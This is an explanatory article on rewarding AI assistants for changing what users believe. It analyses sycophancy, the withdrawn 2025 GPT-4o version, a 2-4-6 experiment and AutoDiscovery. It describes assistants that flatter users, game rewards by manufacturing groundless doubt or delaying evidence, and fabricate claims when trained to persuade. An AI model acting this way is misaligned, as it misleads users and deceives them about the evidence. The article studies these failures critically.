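# Rewarding AI assistants for departing from what users already believe, and the contrarianism this invites

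## Why anyone would reward an assistant for changing minds

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that write text one piece at a time. Developers shape how these models reply partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number called the reward, and repeated updates make the model more likely to write the kinds of reply that score high and less likely to write the kinds that score low. Developers usually reward replies for being correct, helpful or safe, or for pleasing the people who read them.

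A less common idea is to reward a reply for changing what its reader believes. An assistant that only repeats people's opinions back to them teaches them nothing, so a reply that changes someone's opinion seems, at first, to have taught them something, but errors and groundless doubt also change opinions.

### Rewards and agreement

A single update to a model's rewards can change how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o, released in April 2025, whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that had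 limited such behaviour. Trials before the release had raised no alarm because the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users more than the evidence warrants. The opposite fault is contrarianism, disagreeing with users more than the evidence warrants. An assistant that agrees with a user who is right commits neither fault.

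Many researchers trace sycophancy to training on human approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among high-scoring replies. But the habit may start earlier. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. By the end of the stage that teaches a model to imitate sample replies, before any training on human preferences, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. If larger commercial models develop in the same way, a new reward would have to work against a habit the model already has.

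### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

A user's prior is the probability they give a claim before reading the assistant's reply, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The belief shift is the difference between the two.

Sycophantic replies shift beliefs, often by making people surer of what they already thought. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI model about a real conflict from their past. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were more convinced afterward that they had been in the right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. People also tend to like such models, so approval is a poor guard against them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) cite earlier experiments in which users rated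 sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again.

Batista and Griffiths asked what happens to the beliefs of a user who reasons perfectly, but did not measure liking themselves. Their user is trying to discover a pattern in the world and follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. After seeing a first piece of data, d₀, the user holds a probability p(h | d₀) for each hypothesis h. The user then picks one hypothesis, h\*, from this distribution, tells the chatbot about it and receives a new example.

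An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and draws its example from the process that really generates the data. As examples accumulate, the user's beliefs settle on the hypothesis that best predicts that process, and if the true hypothesis is among those under consideration, its probability goes to 1. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect if the user were right. The user does not know this and updates as if the example were independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses users might state and the examples they might then receive, the result is

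E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

On average, then, users' beliefs do not change. Across all users, the chatbot's examples follow the mixture that the users already expected, and evidence that matches expectations on average cannot move beliefs on average.

A toy case shows how this can mislead users as well as waste their time. Suppose only two rules are possible, a narrow one that always produces example x and a broad one that produces x half the time and y the other half. A hundred users think the two equally likely. Fifty name the narrow rule to a sycophantic chatbot, receive x, and raise their probability for the narrow rule from 1/2 to 2/3. The other fifty name the broad rule. About 25 of them receive x and also move to 2/3, while about 25 receive y and lower their probability for the narrow rule to zero. The average across the hundred users is still 1/2. But a user who keeps naming the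 narrow rule sees x every time and reaches 4/5 after the second example and 8/9 after the third. If the broad rule is true, an unbiased chatbot would have had a 7 in 8 chance of exposing the mistake by then by producing a y.

This argument applies even to users who have no vanity or wish to be right, as long as they make a false assumption about where the examples come from. Warning people may not be enough to fix this. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model in which an ideal reasoner can still spiral into false confidence after learning that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The effect also persisted when the chatbot could not make false claims.

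### The experiment with 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In this version the rule was only that all three numbers must be even.

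Each participant played three rounds with an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In every round they saw a sequence, gave their best guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the guess was correct. The researchers varied how the agent behaved between rounds. In the Random Sequence, Rule Disconfirming and Rule Confirming conditions below, they set the agent up to show only sequences that obeyed the true rule.

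| Condition | What the agent did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random Sequence | Took even-number sequences from a fixed random list, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Rule Disconfirming | Chose sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Rule Confirming | Chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
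| Default GPT | Ran the task with no instruction about how to choose sequences | 5.9% |

People who used default GPT, the ordinary chatbot, found the rule least often. People who saw random examples found it five times as often, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, though the comparison was exploratory. Default GPT users also did worse than people who used the disconfirming agent, but by a smaller margin (p = .043 on a one-sided test). The researchers had predicted a difference between the confirming and disconfirming agents, but it was not statistically significant.

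Confidence moved the other way, rising on average by 9.5 points with the confirming agent and 5.4 with Default GPT, but falling by 20.6 with the disconfirming agent and 56.8 with random sequences. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming agent and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming agent.

These figures support the diagnosis well. An assistant can make people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth, and a popular model did this without being told to flatter anyone. The task was abstract and took about five minutes, though, so it was very different from a discussion of politics or medicine. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random-sequence group giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of the confirming group. And since participants could change their guess between rounds, the confidence figures may compare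 ratings of different guesses rather than track belief in one fixed claim.

The agent that deliberately contradicted people's guesses did about half as well as a random list that ignored them, though Batista and Griffiths report no test of that difference. The reason may be that the agent's examples were still tied to what the participant had just said. Against the guess "goes up by two", it might offer 2-8-14, which refutes that guess but fits a similar wrong one, "goes up in equal steps". A random list has no such tie. The mathematical argument points the same way, because the chatbot that leads users to the truth in it is the one that ignores h\*. A chatbot rewarded for changing users' minds has to attend to h\* as closely as a flatterer does.

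### The proposal, and a programmer's question

The proposal itself is short. Take a claim that matters to the user's question. Estimate the probability the user gives it before the reply, estimate the probability they give it after, and pay the assistant more the further apart the two lie. This is the divergence reward. In its simplest form it is

reward = | posterior − prior |,

and more elaborate measures of distance can take the place of the subtraction. Whether the claim is true appears nowhere in the formula.

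Suppose a programmer is 90% sure that a library function is safe to call from several threads, which are parts of one program running at the same time. If the function is unsafe, two simultaneous calls can corrupt each other's data, perhaps so rarely that ordinary testing never catches it. The programmer mentions this belief while asking for help, and the assistant might reply in any of three ways.

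The assistant might agree that the function is safe and continue with the code. If the programmer's confidence then rises from 90% to, say, 95%, the reward is 0.05.

Or it might correct the programmer with evidence. The assistant quotes the documentation's warning that the function keeps its working data in shared memory, and supplies a ten-line test that exposes the fault. The programmer runs the test and sees it fail, and their confidence drops to 10%. The reward is 0.80.

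The last reply is an example of manufactured doubt, which means lowering someone's confidence without evidence that justifies it. The assistant says that code with several threads is treacherous, that many experienced people have been caught out by functions they trusted, and that it would not be so sure. These remarks are true of threads in general but aren't evidence about this function. The programmer becomes uneasy, their confidence drops to 50%, and the reward is 0.40.

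If the function is unsafe, the ranking of these rewards seems reasonable, because the real correction earns the most and bare agreement, which would have left a bug in the program, earns almost nothing. If the function is safe, the first reply was right, but the doubt still earned eight times as much. An invented line of documentation, stated confidently enough, could earn as much as a real one. Because the programmer starts at 90%, their belief can rise by only ten points but fall by ninety, so only replies that tell them they are wrong can earn large rewards.

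This is a case of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and it applies strongly to training rewards because training optimizes so hard for whatever scores well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this usually happens. Developers cannot score their true aim directly, so they train on a stand-in for it. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but later the model finds replies that raise the score while serving the aim worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing against an imperfect learned reward eventually lowered performance on a better one. Belief shift could be a fair measure of how informative an assistant is, as long as nobody trains the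 assistant on it.

### What kind of evidence exists

No developer appears to have reported training an assistant on the raw divergence reward, but developers have reported training against sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. Anthropic found that its model Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% of those where they did not. People pushed back most often when asking for guidance about relationships, so the company built artificial relationship-guidance conversations to train on. Such methods can go too far and produce a model that rejects users who are right, but they do not reward the model for how far a user's belief moves.

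The case for and against the divergence reward therefore rests on theory and on similar rewards. The closest ones reward a model for moving someone in a direction the designer chose, whereas the divergence reward would reward movement in any direction. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models for raising a simulated juror's belief in a defendant's guilt, and the number of fabricated claims more than quadrupled. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) describes a reward for moving a simulated user towards a target state, combined with a second term for reading the user's state of mind accurately.

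Another related method, *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal et al., 2025), involves no user. It searches for scientific hypotheses by rewarding those that change a language model's own belief once the model sees the result of a test on real data. The test makes this much safer, because the belief changes in response to an experiment and the system cannot simply persuade itself. Even so, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) identifies a flaw. If the prior stays fixed while findings accumulate, the method keeps rewarding variations on what the search has already found.

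The most encouraging related result comes from Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They had a model answer each question many times and predict how its other answers would be distributed, then rewarded answers that were more common than predicted. The share of answers the model reversed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. After comparing four such schemes, they conjecture that the improvement comes from surprise, meaning the extra reward for rarer answers. However, their scheme measures surprise against the model's own answers, not against any person's prior beliefs.

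## How the reward is computed: estimating the prior and measuring the change

A developer cannot see either number in | posterior − prior |, so someone has to estimate what the user believed before and after the reply, then choose how to measure the distance between the two estimates. Those choices affect which replies score well before any training begins.

### Finding out what the user believed

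The most direct way to measure a user's prior, and how much it changes, is to ask. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in the UK rate their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated the statements again. This works well in a paid experiment, but an assistant that asked for a probability before every answer would soon annoy people, and the question might prompt them to reconsider the claim before the assistant had answered.

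A developer could instead have a model infer the belief from the conversation. The programmer in the earlier example said how sure they were, but most users don't, and many never state the belief at all. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose Python program stops because it cannot find a package. The user asks the assistant to reinstall the package, but it is already installed in a different Python environment from the one the program is using. The request makes sense only if the user believes the package is missing, so a model can infer that belief from the request.

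Another way to infer a user's beliefs is to ask the assistant what it has assumed about the user. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models score their assumptions from 0 to 1, including how far the user wants validation and how far the user is right. The second score records the model's opinion of the user's position rather than the user's prior, and the two differ when a user is certain of a claim that the model thinks is false.

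The last option is a user simulator, a model that stands in for a person and reports beliefs before and after a reply. The developer can assign the simulator's prior. Wei and colleagues told their simulated juror to start with a probability of convicting of either 0.5 or 0.1. The model in training played the prosecutor and sent three messages, and the juror gave a new probability after each one. The reward was the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Assigning the prior removes the need to estimate it during training, but developers can't assign the beliefs of real users.

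### Measuring the belief again

The developer can estimate the posterior in the same ways, by asking the user again, having the simulator output a new probability, or inferring the belief from the user's next reply. That reply is often weak evidence, since a user who says "thanks" may have changed their mind or just given up arguing.

In a longer conversation, the developer also has to decide when to measure the user's belief. Suppose an assistant lowers the programmer's confidence from 90% to 50% in one reply and raises it back to 90% in the next. If each reply is rewarded for the absolute shift it causes, the assistant receives a total of 0.80, even though the programmer ends up where they started. If the reward is based only on the difference between the first belief and the last, as Wei and colleagues' was, the assistant gets nothing.

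### A surprising reply and a changed mind

A reward for replies that the user would not have expected would measure something different from a change in beliefs, though it may seem simpler. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two standard definitions of surprise. Shannon surprise is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the observation, so it is high whenever something improbable happens. Bayesian surprise is the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after the observation. In the paper's example, a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Every throw has high Shannon surprise because each landing point is very improbable, but someone who already understands the board learns nothing from any of them.

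The divergence reward is a form of Bayesian surprise, so unusual wording is rewarded only if it changes what the user believes. If the assistant confirmed in rhyming couplets that the programmer's function was safe, the text would be very improbable, but the programmer's belief might not change at all. A flat "no, it isn't" is ordinary English and could change that belief a lot.

### Choosing a distance

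The absolute shift treats every percentage point alike. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, does not. For a claim that is either true or false, with prior p and posterior q, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. The result is large when the user now takes seriously something they had almost ruled out. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

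If a user's confidence in a claim falls from 95% to 50%, the probability they give to its being false rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%. The score is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05), or 0.83 nats. If their confidence instead rises from 50% to 95%, the score is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5), or 0.49 nats. Both changes are 45 points, but making a confident person doubtful scores about two-thirds more than making a doubtful person confident.

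The gap widens as the user's prior approaches certainty. A user who starts at 50% can yield at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however sure they become. A user who falls from 99.9% to 50% yields 2.76 nats. From the same starting point, completely reversing someone's opinion yields more than leaving them in doubt (a fall from 95% to 5% yields 2.65 nats), but it is usually harder to do.

This asymmetry depends on the order of the two distributions. Bayesian surprise conventionally puts the posterior first, which gives a higher reward for creating doubt than for creating confidence. If a developer writes KL(p ‖ q) instead, the two scores swap.

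A third option is to reward a reply only when the user changes sides, meaning their belief crosses 50%. The table shows each distance for the three replies the programmer might have received.

| Reply | Change in belief | Absolute shift | KL divergence (nats) | Reaches or crosses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% to 95% | 0.05 | 0.02 | No |
| Manufactured doubt | 90% to 50% | 0.40 | 0.51 | Yes |
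| Correction with evidence | 90% to 10% | 0.80 | 1.76 | Yes |

The replies rank in the same order under all three distances, but the gaps differ. Groundless doubt earns eight times as much reward as agreement under the absolute shift and about thirty times as much under KL divergence. With a crossing rule, neither agreement nor a doubt that leaves the user's belief at 55% earns any reward.

### AutoDiscovery, a working example

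*AutoDiscovery*, the hypothesis search described earlier, applies these calculations to a language model's own beliefs, so it can query the model about them as many times as needed.

The system starts with a dataset. A group of language-model agents plans an experiment, states a hypothesis that predicts the result, writes and runs the code, and checks that the experiment followed the plan. To measure the prior, the system prompts the model to judge whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the results. With GPT-4o, it repeats this 30 times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ. It then shows the model the results and prompts it another 30 times.

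The system turns these answers into Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability. A Beta distribution has two parameters that act like counts of "true" and "false" answers, and it becomes narrower as the counts grow. If k of n answers are "true" before the results and m of n are "true" afterwards, then

prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

posterior = Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (n − k) + (n − m)).

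The posterior includes the earlier answers, so strong prior opinions partly persist. Suppose the model outputs "true" 24 times out of 30 before the experiment and 3 out of 30 after it. The prior is Beta(25, 7), with an average of 0.78, and the posterior is Beta(28, 34), with an average of 0.45.

Bayesian surprise is then the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, but it counts only if the average belief has reached or crossed 0.5. Here it has crossed, and the surprise is about 7.6 nats. Applying the simpler true-or-false formula to the two averages gives only 0.26. The Beta version also depends on how narrow the prior was, so scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

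The system uses these surprises to decide what to investigate next. It arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis grows out of earlier ones, and gives every branch the score

(surprising findings in the branch / visits to the branch) + C √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch).

The first part favours branches that have often produced surprises. The second favours branches the search has rarely visited, and the constant C sets the balance between the two parts. After choosing a branch, the system proposes a new hypothesis based on the experiments already on it, tests the hypothesis and updates the counts back to the root. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and game-playing programs use it too. In the original version, each finding counted as 1 if it was surprising and 0 if not.

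With a budget of 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more results that counted as surprising than other search strategies did. All the strategies used the same measure of surprise, so this result supports AutoDiscovery's tree search but doesn't show whether the measure is good.

A study with human judges is better evidence on that question. The judges had master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects, and the paper treats them as experts, though their familiarity with the datasets varied. When the search was guided by comparing the model's beliefs before and after the evidence, the judges agreed with the system on 67% of the discoveries it classed as surprising. When the researchers guided the search by asking the model directly whether each hypothesis surprised it, the figure was 11%.

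More of the surprising findings moved the model from "supported" to "unsupported" than the other way. This may be because the agents write each hypothesis as a prediction of what the experiment will show. The model therefore probably gives most hypotheses a high probability at the start, and a high probability can fall further than it can rise.

As a safeguard, AutoDiscovery changes a belief only after an experiment has run, and the experiments seem to have been sound. Two people checked 175 of them on one dataset and judged about 98% valid and about 98% faithfully carried out. Chat replies have no such safeguard, because the assistant itself writes the text that changes the user's belief.

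### What the revision changed

A February 2026 revision of AutoDiscovery deals mostly with how the system measures beliefs. It reports that yes-or-no answers exaggerate the strength of a belief, since a model that leans moderately towards a claim can answer "true" almost every time. The revised system offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

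It also lets the model decline to comment. This separates a model with strong evidence on both sides, which should have a narrow distribution around 0.5, from one with no information about the subject, which should have a wide distribution. A single probability could not distinguish the two. Another new setting controls how much weight the experiment gets relative to the prior.

The developers also replaced KL divergence with the change in the average belief, a calculation close to simple subtraction. They found this easier to interpret and sufficient for guiding the search. They also made the reward grow with the size of the change, because the all-or-nothing version had discarded useful information from hypotheses near the 50% line.

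One of their tests is important for anyone who plans to use a model as a simulated user. GPT-4o gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a probability of 0.96. The researchers then showed it 25 statements that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, and its probability dropped to 0.51. The new answer reflected only the balance of the statements, not the model's earlier probability. Combining the old and new answers with the Beta formula gave 0.74.

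Even 0.74 may be too low. If the fifty statements are equally strong, they cancel out, and applying Bayes' rule to the hypothesis itself would leave the probability at 0.96. A developer who used the model's raw answers in a divergence reward would have rewarded this balanced list for a shift of 0.45, or about 0.9 nats.

The prior can also go out of date. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* updated AutoDiscovery's priors as findings accumulated, but the search followed almost the same path as before. To redirect the search, the researchers also had to change how the system picked hypotheses, partly by steering it towards ones unlike those it had already tested.

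### When the user never states the belief

AutoDiscovery can query the language model whose beliefs it measures, but a chat assistant usually has to guess what its user believes. Several recent studies have tested how well models do this.

In BASIS, Ruan and colleagues wrote 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief, and graded models from 0 to 100 on how well they described that belief. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 42 and 68, depending on the subject area, when it saw only the request and what the user had observed. After ten turns of conversation, it averaged between 63 and 75. Conversation helps, but these scores only measure how well a model describes a belief in words. Computing the reward also requires knowing how strongly the user holds the belief, and a model can work out that a user thinks a package is missing without knowing whether they are 60%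 or 99% sure.

Predicting the posterior seems to be harder than estimating the prior. On the benchmark *HugAgent* (2025), GPT-4o identified a person's belief correctly 58% of the time with no information about them and 75% of the time with a transcript of what that person had said. It predicted how the belief would change correctly 40% of the time without the transcript and 63% of the time with it. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better, but they would still have to guess how a person will react to something that person has not yet read.

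Models can also miss a belief when it is embedded in a question that seems innocent. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues give an example from a collection of questions containing false beliefs about cancer, which asks when a man with early-stage rectal cancer could travel after his colostomy surgery. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the user the maximum score for being right because it judged planning a trip to be reasonable. A reward based on that score would not register the mistaken belief, so it could not credit a reply for correcting it.

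### Guessing from who the user seems to be

When users have said little, a developer might estimate their beliefs from what people like them tend to think. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested this by having nine small open models predict whether members of an online debating site would agree or disagree with a statement. The models' average score was 50.5 with no information about the person, close to guessing. It rose to 56.0 with demographic details, 56.5 with the person's earlier opinions and 57.8 with both. The best model reached 63.5. Demographics helped most with politics and religion, while earlier opinions were more useful for subjects such as cars and travel.

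Larger models also have trouble estimating what users already believe. Pohl and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, details of each participant's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, and asked what opinion that person had started with. None of the six reproduced the real spread of opinions, and they underestimated how many people held strong views. This is a problem for a divergence reward, which is largest when people with strong views come to doubt them.

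Models may also be wrong about who the user is. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who introduced themselves and then chatted about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character. In one conversation, a man asked about clothing design and the model began treating him as a woman. All three models in the study made assumptions about gender that contradicted what some users had told them. The study did not measure opinions, but a prior that depends on identity will inherit these mistakes.

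### Simulated users are easier to move

A user simulator avoids these guesses during training, but it can get both the prior and the change wrong. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 models to create "digital twins" of 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to change their own. The twins' initial beliefs correlated with the real ones at 0.31 at best. The twins also changed their beliefs more than the people had, and with 11 of the 12 models they followed the opinions around them more closely.

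The results from Pohl and colleagues are more mixed. Given each person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no significant overall lean in their predictions of the final one. But real people mostly kept their opinions, while the simulated people changed theirs more often and by smaller amounts. A reward computed from these simulators would credit many small shifts that no real reader would have made.

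The simulators also respond to different things than people do. Pohl and colleagues found essentially no relation between the models' and the participants' rankings of which comments were most convincing. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found only slight agreement between models' and people's judgments of persuasive arguments, scoring 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. New content and assertive language swayed people more, while surface formatting and text that stayed close to the topic swayed the models more. The models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. A reply could therefore earn a high reward in training for features that real users would barely notice.

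A simulated belief can move a long way. Wei and colleagues simulated a juror, and the version they called stubborn began with a 10% probability of convicting. Three messages from a small prosecutor model that had not yet been trained to persuade raised this by 49 points on average. Few people would call a juror who moved that much stubborn, though the study had no human jurors for comparison.

One possible repair is to tell the simulator how to update. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave simulated decision-makers explicit rules from psychology and economics. A cautious person, for example, might follow

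posterior = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior,

where a larger χ means more reluctance to change. If Bayes' rule says that someone at 95% should drop to 50%, a person with χ = 0.5 stops at 72.5%. Large models could follow such rules approximately. Small ones mostly could not, though training reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings outside the range they had trained on. Even models told to follow Bayes' rule still reacted to the order in which they received the evidence, which the rule says should make no difference. And the method leaves a developer needing to know χ for the person on the other end of the conversation.

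### What the errors do to the reward

Random errors in these estimates do not cancel out, because the absolute shift counts every difference as positive. Suppose the estimates of the prior and the posterior are each wrong by ten points, up or down, and the reply has changed nothing. Half the time the two errors match and the reward is zero, and the other half they have opposite signs and the reward is 0.20. The assistant therefore averages 0.10 for having no effect, twice what it earned for agreeing with the programmer. Under a reward that counts direction, like the one Wei and colleagues used, the same errors would average out to zero.

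KL divergence is also too sensitive to the prior when the user starts out nearly certain. For a user who ends at 50%, the reward is 0.83 nats if they started at 95% and 1.61 nats if they started at 99%. Few people could say whether they are 95% or 99% sure, but the choice almost doubles the reward.

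## When moving a belief is the same as improving it

Even if a developer could read a user's beliefs perfectly, the divergence reward could differ from the user's gain in accuracy. For a yes-or-no claim, simple algebra gives the exact difference.

### How much the reward overpays

Let p be the user's prior, q their posterior, and t the probability a careful reasoner would reach after weighing everything the user already knew and everything in the reply.

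The logarithmic score is one way to measure accuracy. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the user gave to whatever turned out to be the case, and it is a proper scoring rule, so people do best on average by stating what they really believe. If the claim is true, the reply changes the user's score by ln(q/p). If it is false, the change is ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Weighting these by t and 1 − t gives the expected gain in accuracy:

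gain = t ln(q/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = KL(t ‖ p) − KL(t ‖ q).

This is the distance between the user's belief and the warranted one before the reply, minus the same distance afterwards. The divergence reward in its KL form, KL(q ‖ p), averages the same two logarithms with different weights. The gain uses t, while the reward uses q, the belief the user ended up with. The reward is therefore the user's own estimate of how much they have learned, made on the assumption that their new belief is right. A misled user will overestimate this, and the reward repeats the mistake. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

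KL(q ‖ p) − gain = (q − t)(logit q − logit p),

where logit x = ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The second bracket is positive if the user's belief rose and negative if it fell. The reward is therefore too high exactly when the reply has pushed the user beyond t in the direction of the push, which includes any push the evidence did not call for. If the user stops short of t, the reward is too low.

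Suppose the programmer's 90% confidence that the function is safe is well founded, because nine in ten such functions are safe. Vague warnings about threads lower that confidence to 50%, although t is still 0.9. The programmer's accuracy score then falls by 0.59 in the nine cases out of ten where the function is safe, and rises by 1.61 in the tenth. On average the score falls by 0.37, but the assistant still earns a reward of 0.51 nats.

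Suppose the assistant instead searches the library's bug reports and finds a complaint about this function. Such searches find a complaint about every unsafe function and one in nine safe ones. Bayes' rule then takes the odds that the function is safe from 9 to 1 down to even, so the right answer is 50%, and the reward and the gain are both 0.51.

| What the assistant did | Change in belief | Warranted belief | Reward (nats) | Gain in accuracy (nats) |
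|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave vague warnings | 90% to 50% | 90% | 0.51 | −0.37 |
| Found a complaint | 90% to 50% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Agreed, with no new evidence | 90% to 95% | 90% | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Supplied a test that fails | 90% to 10% | 1% | 1.76 | 2.15 |

The reward equals the gain when q = t, but training on it would not teach a model to stop there, because the gain peaks at t while the reward keeps growing as the user moves further from the prior. If the assistant used the complaint to push the programmer past 50% and down to 10%, the reward would rise from 0.51 to 1.76. The gain would fall to zero, because 10% is as far from the warranted 50% as 90% was.

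### What honest evidence can earn

A developer who sees only the two beliefs cannot tell the vague warnings from the complaint in a single conversation, but can over many conversations if users are rational. Rational here means that users follow Bayes' rule, know how the assistant chose its evidence, and start with calibrated beliefs, so that claims they consider 90% likely are true 90% of the time.

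Suppose a hundred such programmers are each 90% sure that a different function is safe, and ten of the functions are unsafe. An honest search finds complaints about those ten and about ten of the ninety safe ones. The twenty programmers who see complaints drop to 50%, and the other eighty become certain that their function is safe. The average posterior is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, the same as the prior.

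This holds for any honest evidence. If a rational person could predict that the evidence would lower their confidence on average, they would already have lowered it. So an honest assistant can cause large drops in confidence only some of the time, and smaller rises have to balance them. The assistant that gives vague warnings instead lowers the confidence of all hundred programmers to 50%, with no rises to balance the drops.

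The average reward follows a similar rule. It equals the information conveyed, which is the average fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is 0.33 nats at 90% confidence, 0.69 at 50% and zero at certainty. The search lowers the programmers' average entropy from 0.33 to 0.14, and the average reward is the difference, 0.19.

Since entropy cannot fall below zero, an honest assistant can average at most 0.33 nats with these programmers, even if it proves the truth about every function. An assistant that gives the vague warnings gets 0.51 nats every time. When users are well calibrated and fairly confident, an assistant can get over 50% more reward by raising groundless doubts than by proving the truth.

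### Which distances measure information

The match between average reward and information conveyed depends on the choice of distance. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news to someone facing some decision. That value is how much better the person expects to do by acting on the new belief than on the old one. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it has three properties:

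- News that leaves a belief unchanged scores zero.
- No news scores less than zero.
- When two pieces of news arrive one after the other, their order makes no difference to the expected total.

KL divergence has all three properties, and so does the squared shift, (q − p)². The absolute shift lacks the third. To see why, suppose the assistant can also read the function's source code, which settles the question. If it shows the programmer the code first, the bug reports won't move the programmer's belief any further, but if it shows the bug reports first, the belief may move twice.

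| Distance | Average total, code first | Average total, bug reports first |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute shift | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Squared shift | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under the absolute shift, an assistant that already had the answer would earn 44% more by first leading some users into doubt. All the evidence is true and the programmer ends up with the same belief, so the extra reward comes only from the temporary doubt. Frankel and Kamenica prove more generally that, among payments that are never negative and are zero when beliefs don't change, only the valid measures never give a seller of information a reason to delay it.

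Some valid measures depend on a particular decision. Suppose the programmer will add a lock to the code unless they are at least 80% sure the function is safe. A drop from 90% to 85% then scores 0, and a drop from 90% to 50% scores 0.3, because 50% is 30 percentage points below the threshold. A flat bonus for crossing the threshold is not valid, because evidence delivered in two parts can move someone across it and back, earning the bonus twice.

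Even with a valid measure, the reward can be too large, because the value of the news still depends on the user's new belief being right. If the reward is the squared shift and accuracy is scored by the matching squared error, the excess is 2(q − t)(q − p), which is positive in the same cases as before.

### A test for movement without information

The rule about averages also gives developers a way to look for persuasion without information. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test of whether changing beliefs could be rational that requires no knowledge of the evidence behind them. They measure movement by the squared shift, added up over successive changes, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational person, expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty.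 The proof rests on one identity:

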